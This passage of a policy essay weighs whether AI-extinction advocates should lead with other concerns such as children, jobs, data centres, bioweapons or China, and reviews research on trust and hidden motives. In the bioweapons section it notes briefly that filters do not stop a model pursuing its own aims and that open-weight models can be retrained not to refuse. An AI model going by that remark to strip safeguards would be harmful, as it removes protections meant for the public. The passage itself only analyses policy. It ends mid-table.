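People who don't want a data centre usually try to stop it from being built. Andy Masley, who writes about AI's environmental effects and also worries about catastrophic risks, argued in a 2026 essay that this does very little for safety. If one county turns a developer away, other counties are usually competing for the project. Companies train their most advanced models at perhaps a dozen sites, and as far as Masley knew, no local campaign had blocked one of those. The campaigns mostly restrict the capacity to run finished models for customers. This makes AI slower and more expensive for the public, while the training that worries Masley continues.

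State bans may not do much more. Masley reports an estimate by Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, that a one-year ban in one state delays AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours. Even that assumes that nobody builds the blocked data centres elsewhere. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) counts 14 state legislatures that have introduced restrictions. If all 14 states imposed one-year bans and each ban delayed progress by 10 hours, the total delay would be 140 hours, or just under six days. Adding up delays this way would be misleading for a much wider ban, because developers would run out of other states to move to and the ban would start to affect the big training sites.

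New York is the only state with a ban so far. In July 2026 its governor paused for up to a year state environmental permits for data centres that use at least 50 megawatts (Brookings, *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*). There was little for the pause to stop, because New York has almost no data centres (Izaguirre 2026, *New York, a state without nearly any data centers*).

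Supporters of a wider ban agree that developers move elsewhere. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line. The institute, which studies the power of technology companies, concludes that the restriction should be national. Masley also makes an exception for a national moratorium, and thinks it could possibly be good policy if strict export controls stop China from catching up.

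The best case for the data-centre argument is that small campaigns build the political strength needed for larger ones. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* counts more than 800 local groups in 49 states and says opposition to data centres blocked or delayed $130 billion of construction in the first quarter of 2026. That figure overstates the effect on AI, since it includes delayed projects that companies will still finish, but no protest about extinction has had a comparable effect on the industry. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) calls the opposition "just a starting point" for pressing states to regulate AI itself.

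There are signs of such a progression. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have proposed a federal moratorium on AI data centers. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez says it should last until the country has a framework for "the existential harm AI poses to our society". The bill's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), quotes Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes humanity out. The sponsors, at least, have connected data centers to the larger danger, though Congress has not passed their bill.

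It is less clear that the protesters have. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the local disputes as a proxy for public anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. Masley thinks the disputes are mostly about the data centres themselves. He cites a Heatmap poll that let opponents explain their reasons in their own words, in which very few mentioned anything like catastrophic risk. Even if Brookings is right, anxiety about jobs and daily life does not amount to a demand for safety testing.

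Events in New York fit Masley's view better. *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that a stricter bill was on its way to the governor in December, with support from upstate residents and environmental groups. The campaign is growing, but its goal is stricter rules for data centres.

The next steps that Schneier on Security proposes also show how a movement can grow without getting closer to preventing extinction. They include taxing AI computation and building "Public AI", which the public would control. A tax might slow the industry a little. A public AI programme might spread power more fairly, but it would also add another organisation building AI.

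Masley worries that data-centre bans could make better laws harder to pass. If one candidate wants to regulate the most advanced models and another wants to ban data centres, voters may see the second as tougher on AI. A politician who has backed a moratorium can also claim to have dealt with the issue. If bans scattered computing power among smaller buildings or sent it abroad, it would be harder to see who is training what, which matters to anyone who wants an international agreement. *Sanders's data center moratorium is risky strategy for AI* argues that an American construction ban would not slow China, and calls instead for a treaty against superintelligence that inspectors would enforce by monitoring data centres.

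Complaints about data centres' electricity use are better supported than those about water. Masley considers the popular claims about water badly misleading, and cites a headline that seemed to blame a data centre's everyday use for dry taps when the story was about its construction. On electricity, the AI Now Institute points out that a new data centre can raise bills across a whole utility region. Data Center Watch reports that projects needing more than 12 gigawatts in total, over a third of the state's record peak demand, were seeking grid connections in New York. Not all of those projects are data centres, and developers will abandon many of them, but a grid operator can't ignore requests on that scale.

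### Bioweapons

A warning about bioweapons concerns what a model can do, so it leads naturally to testing models before release, filters that block dangerous requests, and limits on publishing a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that let anyone run a copy. These measures suit extinction risk better than retraining or planning rules do, because an engineered pandemic could itself be a catastrophe and a regulator that tests for one dangerous ability can test for others.

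The fit is still incomplete, because most of these measures protect against bad users. A filter that detects a terrorist's request will not stop a model from pursuing its own aims, and it may not apply inside the company. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the US government was relying mainly on such filters. He expects this to lead to a clash over open-weight models, since anyone who downloads the weights can train the model not to refuse.

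Some advocates have claimed more than the evidence showed. In *Propaganda or Science* (2023), 1a3orn, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, checked every source on biological risk in a policy paper that argued against releasing the weights of highly capable models, and concluded that none provided good evidence. Several relied on a single exercise in which students asked chatbots for help. The exercise had no comparison group that used only a search engine, so nobody could tell whether the chatbots had added anything. The best of the other evidence came from Anthropic, which had not published the data. Open Philanthropy, a major funder of work on AI risk, had paid for almost all the papers that 1a3orn judged inadequate.

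Models have become much more capable since then, and their developers are more worried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. That is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the models do give novices meaningful help.

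*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with the kind of comparison group that 1a3orn had found missing. The researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks and let some use AI models and others only the internet. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet group completed the core tasks, so AI had no detectable effect on the main result, though the AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, and the models tested are now more than a year old.

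An advocate can therefore say that experts cannot rule out that current models would seriously help someone make weapons, and that this justifies testing them. It would be an exaggeration to say that studies have shown amateurs making weapons with open-weight models. Leicht, who takes the danger seriously, thought in 2026 that open models might still fall short of the dangerous level. Testing is justified even without the stronger claim, because its purpose is to find out what a model can do.

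### Competition with China

Officials who dismiss warnings about extinction may listen to an argument about competition with China. Some of the policies it supports would also reduce extinction risk, such as protecting model weights from theft. Export controls on advanced chips might help too, by giving the United States enough of a lead to slow down and work on safety. But the most obvious way to beat a competitor is to develop AI faster, which could leave less time for that work.

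Opponents of regulation already use the argument that way. *New York Data Center Moratorium is Bad for the State and America*, from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the moratorium a setback in a "heated competition with China for global technological supremacy". The institute could say much the same about a law that delayed the release of new models so that they could be tested. An advocate who has been telling legislators that China must not win would find that objection hard to answer.

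Leicht's own objection to a pause shows how strong the racing argument can be. He told ChinaTalk that advanced AI is one of the few things the United States does much better than China, so an agreement to pause only AI would hurt the United States more. China could use the time to develop its chip industry and then resume the race in a stronger position. A fair agreement would have to limit China's chip programme as well, and Leicht thinks this would be extraordinarily difficult to verify.

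Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that the evidence does not support the common story of two countries racing to be first to superintelligence. He also warns that the story can help create the race and make cooperation harder. On this view, an advocate who emphasizes a race with China to win support for safety rules may add to the danger the rules are meant to reduce.

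Talks between the US and Chinese governments in late 2026 give some support to the view that cooperation is possible. In September the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). In November Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", and the Chinese account referred to keeping AI under human control, according to Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

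The US Treasury Secretary said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement mentioned this. The talks are evidence against the claim that China will never discuss limits, but they don't show that either country would accept inspections.

### Whether a broad coalition would drop extinction risk

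An advocate could try to use all these arguments at once and build a coalition of everyone with a grievance against AI. In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), Leicht expects such a coalition to abandon the concern its founders cared about most. He observes that movements hold together around simple, fixed demands, and he thinks AI safety cannot supply one because the useful policies keep changing with the technology. If campaigners had united in 2023 behind a pause at the level of GPT-4, their demand would have been unworkable two years later.

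Progress is also hard to see, because nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits as the numbers change. Without such a measure, the movement would drift towards causes that are easier to explain, such as inequality, the environment or dislike of technology companies. Politicians could satisfy it with popular laws that did nothing for safety. Leicht would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on laws against child sexual abuse material.

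A reader of Leicht's essay doubted that a movement weakens when it changes its demands, noting that many Brexit campaigners regrouped under the same leader with new demands after they won. The reader added that this seldom produces good policy, so most of Leicht's worry remains.

John Sherman, who favours "side roads" to extinction risk, objected much more strongly. In the comments, he called it wrong for a small group in San Francisco to decide who talks about the greatest danger to other people's families, and asked for an example of a mass movement that had succeeded without the masses. Leicht replied that he didn't object to the public getting involved, only to people with a strategy deliberately creating a movement.

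Alex McCoy of Humans First accepts that jobs, children and data centres would come first in a popular movement, but thinks that it would be worse for people who fear extinction to stay out of it. He told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the constituencies that organise will shape the result. If the community concerned about extinction doesn't take part, he said, "its concerns will be left out". Transformer reports that Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political committees, has raised more than $75 million. McCoy thinks that the community could rival that kind of power only by allying with other groups.

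Leicht and McCoy could both be right, since Leicht is predicting what a coalition would demand and McCoy is predicting what would happen without one. They differ most on whether experts can get good safety laws by themselves. Leicht told ChinaTalk that useful measures are available now and need only "technocratic, policymaker-level awareness", which senior officials were gaining because they were alarmed about cyberattacks. McCoy does not think persuasion alone can ever outweigh the industry's money and influence.

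In 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed freeze on state AI laws, and the vote gives McCoy's position some support. The freeze could have blocked state rules on catastrophic risk. Leicht himself credits its defeat to popular opposition, which reached senators through figures such as Steve Bannon and Marsha Blackburn, neither of whom is known mainly for warning about extinction. People with other reasons for opposing the freeze therefore helped to keep state laws like SB 53 possible. But Leicht thinks the opposition worked because senators believed it was genuine, and that they might have dismissed it if AI safety groups had organised it. The vote also blocked a law that advocates opposed, and it is usually easier to unite people against a law than behind the details of a testing requirement.

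PauseAI US has a partial answer to Leicht. It accepts members with any worry about AI as long as they agree with its proposed solutions. An argument is most likely to lead to the wrong remedy when the advocate leaves listeners to work out the remedy themselves. Someone who talks about chatbots and children can immediately ask for outside testing of the underlying models, and refuse to endorse a bill that contains only age limits. This works better for some arguments than for others, because listeners have to see how the remedy addresses the problem. Parents can see why a chatbot should be tested, but testing isn't what a clerk who has lost a job will want.

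The table shows where each argument tends to lead if the advocate does not attach a specific demand.

| Frame | Likely remedy | Fit with reducing extinction risk | How well the claim stands in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | Age limits and parental controls, or testing and liability for chatbots | Poor for age limits; fair for testing, if it also covers models that companies use internally | Strong for individual cases; less clear how common the harm is |
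| Jobs | Retraining, hiring subsidies, taxes or limits on deployment | Poor, unless limits on deployment also starve development of money | Plausible for entry-level office work; false for mass unemployment |
| Data centres | Local or state bans on construction | Very poor for local bans; possibly good for a national one with export controls or a treaty | Fair on electricity; often misleading on water |
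| Bioweapons | Testing, filters and limits on open weights | Good for testing; partial for filters, which restrain users more than models | Experts cannot rule out serious help to novices, but a trial of 2025 models did not detect it |
| China | Faster development, export controls and better security | Harmful if it speeds up development; fair for security | Real competition, but weak evidence of a Chinese race to superintelligence |

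## What happens when audiences learn of the other reason

Advocates who hope for spillover have to ask the same people for support twice. For example, an advocate who helps pass a law on chatbots and children this year might return next year to ask for tests of models that could escape human control. By then, some legislators may have learned that loss of control was the advocate's main reason all along. The credibility the advocate loses with them is the *trust cost* of substitution, which could be larger or smaller than the support gained by leading with children.

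### Credibility as a track record

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a listener who cannot observe a speaker's motives and so uses the speaker's past behaviour to decide whether to trust them. A speaker who repeatedly gives accurate and valuable information becomes credible, and the listener relies more on what that speaker says next.

In a simplified example, a legislator thinks a new adviser is equally likely to be a friend, who always tells the truth, or an opponent, who does so half the time. One accurate message raises the chance that the adviser is a friend to 1/(1 + 1/2), or 67%, and three raise it to 1/(1 + 1/8), or 89%. A single false message cuts it to zero, because a friend would never send one. An opponent who understands this has a reason to be accurate about small matters for a while and then deceive the legislator about a big one. Sobel's theory also describes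 when a speaker benefits from exploiting a reputation in this way.

Substitution fits the theory only partly, because everything the advocate said may have been true. A legislator who checks the claims about chatbots and finds them right has no reason to doubt the advocate's next facts. But she has learned that the advocate chose which facts to mention to serve another goal. She will probably rely less on whatever she cannot check, such as an assurance that a bill has no serious drawbacks or that no further demands will follow. On this reasoning, an advocate whose hidden reason is discovered should lose less trust than one caught in a false claim, and people should mostly lose trust in the advocate's advice.

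People who don't expect to ask an audience for anything again have little reason to protect their reputation with it. Leicht described this attitude among AI policy groups in *The Real Sycophancy Problem* (May 2025). AI was improving quickly, and many people concluded that transformative systems might arrive during Donald Trump's second term, so they felt they had to win over his administration or never get a hearing. Leicht thinks they were wrong about the timing. He expects governments to keep arguing about how to deploy highly advanced AI, and about its effects on jobs and the balance of power, even if it arrives by 2028. He concedes that people who expect AI to improve itself so fast that policy stops mattering could dismiss most of his argument.

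### Two requests to the same hundred people

In an invented example, an advocate makes two requests to the same 100 people. A candid message that leads with extinction wins 8 supporters at first. A message chosen by testing, which leads with something else and hides the advocate's main reason, wins 12. Ordinarily, 90% of supporters stay for the second request, but only 30% of those who discover the hidden reason do.

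The candid advocate has 8 × 0.9, or 7.2, supporters left for the second request. If a share d of the other advocate's supporters discover the hidden reason, that advocate has

12 × [0.9 × (1 − d) + 0.3 × d] = 12 × (0.9 − 0.6d).

The two advocates have the same number of supporters when d, the share of people who find out, is 0.5. If d is lower, the advocate who hid the main reason still has more supporters, including some who found out and stayed.

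The tie point is sensitive to the numbers, as the table shows. Each row changes one thing about the example.

| Change to the example | Share who must discover the hidden reason for the two messages to tie |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| The tested message wins 9 people at first, not 12 | 17% |
| 60% of those who discover the hidden reason stay, not 30% | 100% |
| Discovery also puts off people who said no the first time | 20% |
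| The first request counts as much as the second | No tie: the tested message always does better |

The second row matters because the message that wins a test is usually less persuasive than its test result suggests. An advocate who expects 12 supporters and gets 9 has risked nearly as much trust for a quarter of the expected gain.

The fourth row includes the people whom neither message persuaded at first, 92 for the candid advocate and 88 for the other. Suppose that one in ten of them would agree to the second request, but that none of those who discover a hidden reason would. The candid advocate then has 7.2 + 9.2, or 16.4, supporters. The other has 10.8 + 8.8, or 19.6, if nobody finds out, and loses 1.6 for every tenth of the audience that does. The two tie when 20% of the audience finds out. The tie point falls so far because there are many more unpersuaded people than persuaded ones,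 and a newspaper story about hidden motives reaches both.

The last row favours substitution if the two requests are equally valuable. Even if everyone finds out, the tested message totals 15.6 (12 + 3.6), slightly more than candour's 15.2 (8 + 7.2). Candour can do better only if the later request matters more. It does for an advocate who hopes for spillover, because the first law might contain only age limits for chatbots, while the second is supposed to contain the safety tests.

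More people also learn of the other reason as requests are repeated. If 29% of those still unaware find out before each new request, about half will know by the third request. At 7%, about half will know by the tenth. A person who sees one advertisement will probably never look up who paid for it, but Congressional staff may meet the same advocates for years, and opposing lobbyists have a strong incentive to tell them what else those advocates believe. Hiding a reason is therefore less risky in mass advertising than in a legislator's office.

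### Experiments on disclosure and trust

The share of people who would stay after a discovery, 30% in the example, is a guess. None of the tests of AI messages described so far involved telling people that the speaker had another main reason, so the nearest evidence comes from research on companies, hypocrites and vaccines.

A company that does good works partly for profit is a close parallel, since it can choose which of its two motives to mention. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Perception of Deception* describes surveys of 160 students at a West Coast university in the US. The students perceived deception only when the researchers told them about a company's altruistic goals and left out its commercial ones. Those who became sceptical had mostly already thought about the profit motive before hearing the company talk only about altruism. Sonya Grier, one of the researchers, concluded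 that consumers object to the apparent deception, not to the good works.

If AI advocacy is similar, an advocate runs the greatest risk with listeners who are already suspicious, such as a staff member who has read about the movement's worries about extinction and then hears its representative talk only about jobs. However, the study was small. People might also forgive an advocate for hiding a fear that everyone will die more readily than they forgive a company for hiding a profit motive, because the fear isn't selfish.

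*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) reports five studies that tested whether people dislike hypocrites for sending a false signal about themselves. The first study, with 619 people, used scenarios such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the cheating, but only if they did not know how that character behaved. In the second study, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying outright "I don't do that."

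In the third study, participants had a lower opinion of a hypocrite, who illegally downloaded music and condemned downloading, than of a liar, who downloaded it and denied doing so. They judged the false impression more harshly than the false statement, which suggests that advocates who never say anything false can still lose their audience's respect.

In the fourth study, some characters condemned a misdeed but admitted that they sometimes committed it themselves. Participants judged these "honest hypocrites" no more harshly than people who did the same thing and kept quiet about it. In the fifth, the hypocrites admitted to a different but equally serious misdeed, and participants did not forgive them. So an admission helped only when it corrected the particular false impression the speaker had given. An AI group that says it worries about "a range of issues" would probably get little credit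 for saying so if listeners had come to believe that its main concern was children.

Participants in these studies judged the character of fictional strangers and did not have to give up anything they wanted. A parent who learns that a campaigner for a chatbot law mainly fears human extinction may think less of the campaigner but still want the law.

The results suggest an option missing from the two-request example, which is to lead with jobs and say openly that extinction is the main reason. If 90% of the people this message wins at first stay for the second request, it will end with more supporters than the candid message as long as it starts with more than 8. If 20% of the hidden-reason message's supporters found out, the open message would need to start with at least 10.4 to do better than that one too. The admission might drive away so many listeners that the message wins 8 or fewer,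 but the tests of AI messages did not measure this.

Admitting the other reason can also backfire. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, researchers who studied why hypocrisy is so common conclude that hypocrisy hurts a speaker, but admitting to moral nuance hurts more. They studied people who accept that dishonesty is sometimes acceptable instead of condemning it outright. An advocate who says "I talk about jobs because it works" is making that kind of admission. It may be safer to say "I care about jobs, and I am even more worried about losing control of AI," which discloses the main reason without defending a tactic.

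*Unequal treatment toward copartisans versus non-copartisans is reduced* (2021) reports another experiment, in which participants saw which party a partner claimed to support and then decided how generously to treat that partner. In one condition, the partner could lie about their party. About 70% of participants whose partner claimed to share their party believed the claim, and 49% of those believers treated the partner equitably. Only 24% of those who thought the partner was faking did so, compared with 41% of participants whose partner claimed to support the other party.

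Among believers and doubters combined, about 42% of participants equitably treated a partner who claimed to share their party, almost the same as for a partner who claimed the opposing party. Most participants believed the claim of a shared party, but the doubters penalized the partner enough to cancel nearly all of the advantage, which had been about 9 percentage points when partners could not lie.

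This is the closest we have to a measurement of the example's 30%. Doubters were 48% as likely as believers to be fair. If discovery cut an advocate's support in the same proportion, 44% of people would stay instead of 30%, and the tie point would rise from 50% to 65%. But the researchers did not assign suspicion at random, and suspicious people may be less generous to everyone. The doubters were also reacting to a suspected lie about their partner's identity, which is worse than an omitted reason.

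Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when officials volunteer unwelcome facts about vaccines. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, they compared vague, reassuring messages with messages that were open about a vaccine's features, good or bad, in preregistered experiments on more than 13,000 people, half Danish and half American. Openness about drawbacks made people less willing to accept the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it reduced trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

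For an advocate, the first of these results looks like the choice in the two-request example between more supporters now and more credibility later. The researchers draw the same conclusion in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, arguing that openness secures the long-term trust governments need for revaccination and the next health crisis. That prediction is reasonable, but the experiments compared reactions to messages and did not test whether people who trusted the authorities more also complied more with a second request. The facts withheld were also about the vaccine, not officials' reasons for recommending it. The results therefore apply more directly to an advocate who admits the costs of a safety-testing law than to one who admits to a different main reason, which could affect trust differently.

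A British trial in April 2021 found a smaller benefit from candour. Researchers took messages meant to persuade people to get a COVID vaccine and rewrote them to set out the benefits, risks and uncertainties. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, people found the balanced version no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and those who were neutral or negative about the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. This supports the idea behind the fourth row of the table, that advocates should consider the effect on people they haven't yet persuaded as well as on their supporters.

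Some people say that evasive communication has made them more sceptical. *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 people who were hesitant about the COVID vaccines. Almost 35% said that what scientists and politicians told them had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of that group, or roughly a fifth of everyone surveyed, felt that key information was missing, but more of them, about 91%, complained that the communication was hard to understand. People are not very good at identifying what changed their own minds, and someone who already distrusts vaccines has a motive to blame the officials.

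### Borrowed values and perceived sincerity

Psychologists call it *moral reframing* to argue for a policy from values that matter to the audience but that the policy's usual supporters seldom mention. In *Moral reframing increases support for economically progressive candidates*, Voelkel, Mernyk and Willer (2023) invented a Democratic presidential candidate with left-wing economic policies. In some versions he justified them by equality and social justice, and in others by patriotism, family and respect for tradition. The two experiments had 4,138 participants in total, and the second used a nationally representative sample. On a scale from 0 to 100, the patriotic version raised conservatives' support by 13 points in the first experiment and 10 in the second. Liberals' support did not change significantly.

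These are large effects for a change of wording. They seem to arise because conservatives thought the candidate shared their values, although the evidence for this is only a correlation. If so, conservatives who learned that he did not would lose their reason for the extra support. Conservatives had about the same opinion of the candidate who talked about equality as of one who mentioned no values, so an exposed candidate's support might only fall back to that level, though the experiment on faked partisanship suggests it could fall further.

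The experiments cannot show how audiences react when they learn of a speaker's other reason, because participants had no reason to think that the candidate was pretending. Isiminger and Giner-Sorolla (2024), in *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, point out that participants who read the patriotic arguments also read that the candidate held traditional principles. Conservatives may have supported him because he seemed genuine. They criticize research on reframing for largely ignoring the speaker's credibility, and warn that a speaker who does not seem to share the audience's values may come across as deceitful.

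*Moral Rhetoric, Extreme Positions, and Perceptions of Candidate Sincerity* (2022) reports survey experiments in which politicians seemed more sincere to voters when they took a stance in moral terms, and this did not increase polarisation. So moral language can increase trust, at least while listeners take it at face value. To find out what happens when they no longer do, someone could repeat the experiment by Voelkel and colleagues with an additional group of conservatives, who read the patriotic speech and then learn that the candidate chose it because it tested well.

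### Iraq and herd immunity

People who warn about losing an audience's trust often cite two occasions when American officials explained how they had chosen what to tell the public.

Paul Wolfowitz was the deputy secretary of defense when the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. That May he told Vanity Fair that, for bureaucratic reasons, officials had "settled on the one issue that everyone could agree on", which was weapons of mass destruction. Many people took this as a confession that the weapons had been a pretext. The Pentagon published a transcript, in which Wolfowitz went on to list three fundamental concerns: the weapons, Iraq's support for terrorism and the regime's treatment of its own people. He added that the third would not by itself have justified risking American lives on such a scale.

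In his full remarks, Wolfowitz described something like a coalition whose members agree on a policy for different reasons and publish the reason they share. By his account, the weapons were a real concern. But the public learned about the other reasons after the invasion, when it was too late to weigh them.

When Gallup asked Americans whether the Bush administration had deliberately misled them about the weapons, about three in ten said yes around the time the interview appeared, and about half did by 2005. In between, American inspectors concluded that Iraq had had no stockpiles, and the occupation became long and bloody. The timing suggests that the missing weapons damaged trust in the administration more than the interview did, since most people still believed it when Wolfowitz's remark was in the news. If inspectors had found the weapons, the remark might be mostly forgotten today.

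In the Iraq case, many people also failed to learn that the leading argument was false. In a Fairleigh Dickinson University poll in early 2015, after more than a decade of news coverage, about four in ten Americans still believed that US forces had found an active weapons programme in Iraq. Far fewer people would notice that a true argument was not somebody's main reason.

In December 2020, Anthony Fauci, the best-known American official on infectious diseases, told the New York Times that polls had influenced his public estimates of herd immunity, the point at which so many people are immune that a disease stops spreading. When polls suggested that only about half of Americans would accept a vaccine, he said that herd immunity would take 70% to 75% of the population. When newer polls put the figure at 60% or more, he thought "I can nudge this up a bit" and began to say 80% or 85%. He said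 that new science had also played a part, and that nobody knew the true number, which he believed was between 70% and 90%.

Fauci said openly that he wanted people to take the vaccine in order to end the epidemic, so he did not hide his main reason. But he adjusted a factual estimate to suit his audience, and listeners could not check it. In Sobel's terms, that is more dangerous than hiding a reason, even though all the numbers fell within the range he thought possible.

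Trust in Fauci and in scientists did fall, but the polls do not show that the interview caused the decline. In KFF's surveys, Republicans' trust in Fauci dropped by nearly 30 points between April and September 2020, before the interview. The Pew Research Center found that 87% of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists in April 2020, compared with 84% that November, 77% in December 2021 and 73% in the autumn of 2023. Most of that decline came after the interview, but so did long disputes over school closures and vaccine mandates, and new variants that infected vaccinated people and made herd immunity a much less realistic goal.

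In both cases the officials were wrong about something important as well as less than frank, and a poll cannot separate the effects of the two. Measuring the effect of insincerity alone would require a campaign whose leading argument turned out to be true and whose hidden main reason then became widely known. Campaigns about AI risk that lead with chatbots or data centres could become such a case.

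### Accusations of hidden motives in AI policy

Several critics have already accused people who fear extinction from AI of hiding their motives, and they have different things in mind.

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. In a 2023 discussion paper, Mollie Gleiberman, a researcher at the University of Antwerp, argued that the movement has always talked to newcomers and the general public about global poverty, while its core was concerned with AI and other threats to humanity's long-term future. She is accusing it of nearly pure substitution, in which a movement promotes a popular cause instead of giving its main reason.

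Gleiberman herself described the second agenda as "hidden in plain sight", which supports part of the movement's defence. Its members discussed AI risk on public forums and in published books. Much of the money they moved also went to global health, so poverty was hardly a pretext, and many members gave only to help the poor. But public material does little to inform newcomers who have never heard of it. Whether the introductions misled them depends on whether organisers led with poverty because they cared about it most or because it recruited better, and their reasons probably differed.

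Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy, the funder mentioned earlier in connection with research on bioweapons, was paying for AI policy fellows in Congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through an intermediary, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics told him that the network was steering Washington's attention away from harm that AI was already doing and towards speculative catastrophes, and steering policy towards rules that might suit the leading AI companies.

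Open Philanthropy listed its grants to Horizon on its website, and outside groups have long paid for fellows in Congress, including scientists and engineers. Both facts are good answers to a charge of secrecy, but weaker ones to a legislator who took advice from a fellow without knowing who had paid for the post or what the funder feared. The source of a fellow's salary also doesn't prove what the fellow believes, and some fellows may have cared mostly about privacy or chips.

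David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. He wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into supporting rules that would burden its smaller competitors. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described his fear of AI.

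Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company had supported California's SB 53, whose main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A company that wanted to crush start-ups would have backed a law that covered them. Anthropic's support for the bill is therefore good evidence against the motive Sacks alleged, though it doesn't rule out other commercial motives, since a reputation for safety may help Anthropic win customers.

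In the first two cases, the critics said that people had played down their fear of catastrophe. Clark had emphasized his, and Sacks treated it as a cover story. An advocate who leads with extinction can therefore be accused of hiding the real reason, just like one who leads with jobs, except that the supposed hidden reason is money rather than extinction.

Leicht is more sympathetic to AI policy groups than these critics are, but thinks some of the groups earned the suspicion. After the 2024 election, he observed, groups added a passage about beating China or securing American leadership to nearly every proposal, sometimes after years of recommending strict regulation on left-of-centre grounds. Some called their projects "America First" just because they would take place in the United States. Leicht thinks political operatives can see what such groups are doing. A clumsy imitation can also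 suggest that its writers know little about conservatives or look down on them. Many of the groups were young, had recently moved from San Francisco to Washington, and had no trusted Republican to speak for them.

In the two-request example, the advocate at least wins 12 people before anyone discovers the hidden reason. Leicht describes an audience that recognizes the hidden reason the first time it hears the argument. An advocate facing that audience loses trust without ever winning the 12, and also loses the standing of a neutral expert whom officials might call after a crisis, which a candid advocate keeps.

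Leicht expected a second loss, this one among Democrats. A group can make its conversion credible only by taking positions that lose it friends, so Democrats would remember whatever it did to please Republicans. He thought such groups would most likely fail to change Republican policy and still sound right-wing enough for Democrats to reject them. He also warned that Republicans might well lose the 2026 midterm elections and the next presidential election, after which these groups would need the Democrats they had alienated.

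He offers no data for any of this, and the experiments by Voelkel and colleagues are slight evidence against the second loss, since liberals did not significantly punish a Democrat for talking about patriotism and tradition. But that candidate kept his left-wing policies, and participants read about him only once, whereas a Democratic staff member who has watched a group praise the other party for four years knows much more about that group.

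Leicht accepts some arguments that appeal to Republicans. He thinks groups that have always worried about Chinese competition or excessive regulation should say so. Other groups, he writes, felt closer to the Republicans but pretended otherwise while Joe Biden was president. When the Republicans came to power, these groups could no longer sound sincere even though they were. Sobel's theory predicts the same result, because a listener who cannot see a speaker's motives can judge only by the speaker's record.

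Opponents will look for inconsistencies in any case. *The motivated appeal to hypocrisy* proposes that people accuse others of hypocrisy mostly when they want to dismiss a message that threatens them. The hypothesis concerns individuals protecting their self-image, but a company facing a costly safety law has a more obvious motive to make the same accusation.

False accusations weaken the case for candour, because candid advocates lose supporters to them too. Suppose 30% of the candid advocate's supporters wrongly come to believe that the advocate has a hidden motive, and leave as readily as people who discover a real one. The candid advocate then has 8 × (0.9 − 0.6 × 0.3), or about 5.8, supporters for the second request, and the tie point rises from 50% to 70%. If listeners believed every accusation, true or false, an advocate would gain nothing from candour.

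A candid advocate can answer with evidence. A legislator who wonders what John Sherman really wants can listen to his podcast, which is openly about the risk of extinction. But Sacks made his accusation in October 2025 though Anthropic's founders had been warning publicly about catastrophic risk for years.

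## What substitution does to advocates and recruits

Substitution can harm a movement internally as well as reduce outsiders' trust in it. Advocates who repeat an argument for years may change their own minds, and people who join because of it may want the movement to work on something else. Advocates who keep their main reason quiet may also lose track of how many colleagues share it.

### Coming to believe the pitch

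Debating competitions are a good place to study whether people come to believe what they argue, because organisers assign sides at random. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions. Debaters learned which side they were on, prepared for 15 minutes and answered questions just before they spoke. They estimated the probability that factual statements helpful to one side were true, and the chance that the side in favour of the motion would win most of the parallel debates in other rooms. They could win money for accurate answers. They also divided a donation between a neutral charity and one whose cause favoured one side.

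The table shows how far apart the two sides were, with each leaning towards the position it had to argue.

| Measure | Gap just before the debate | Gap after an hour of debate |
|---|---|---|
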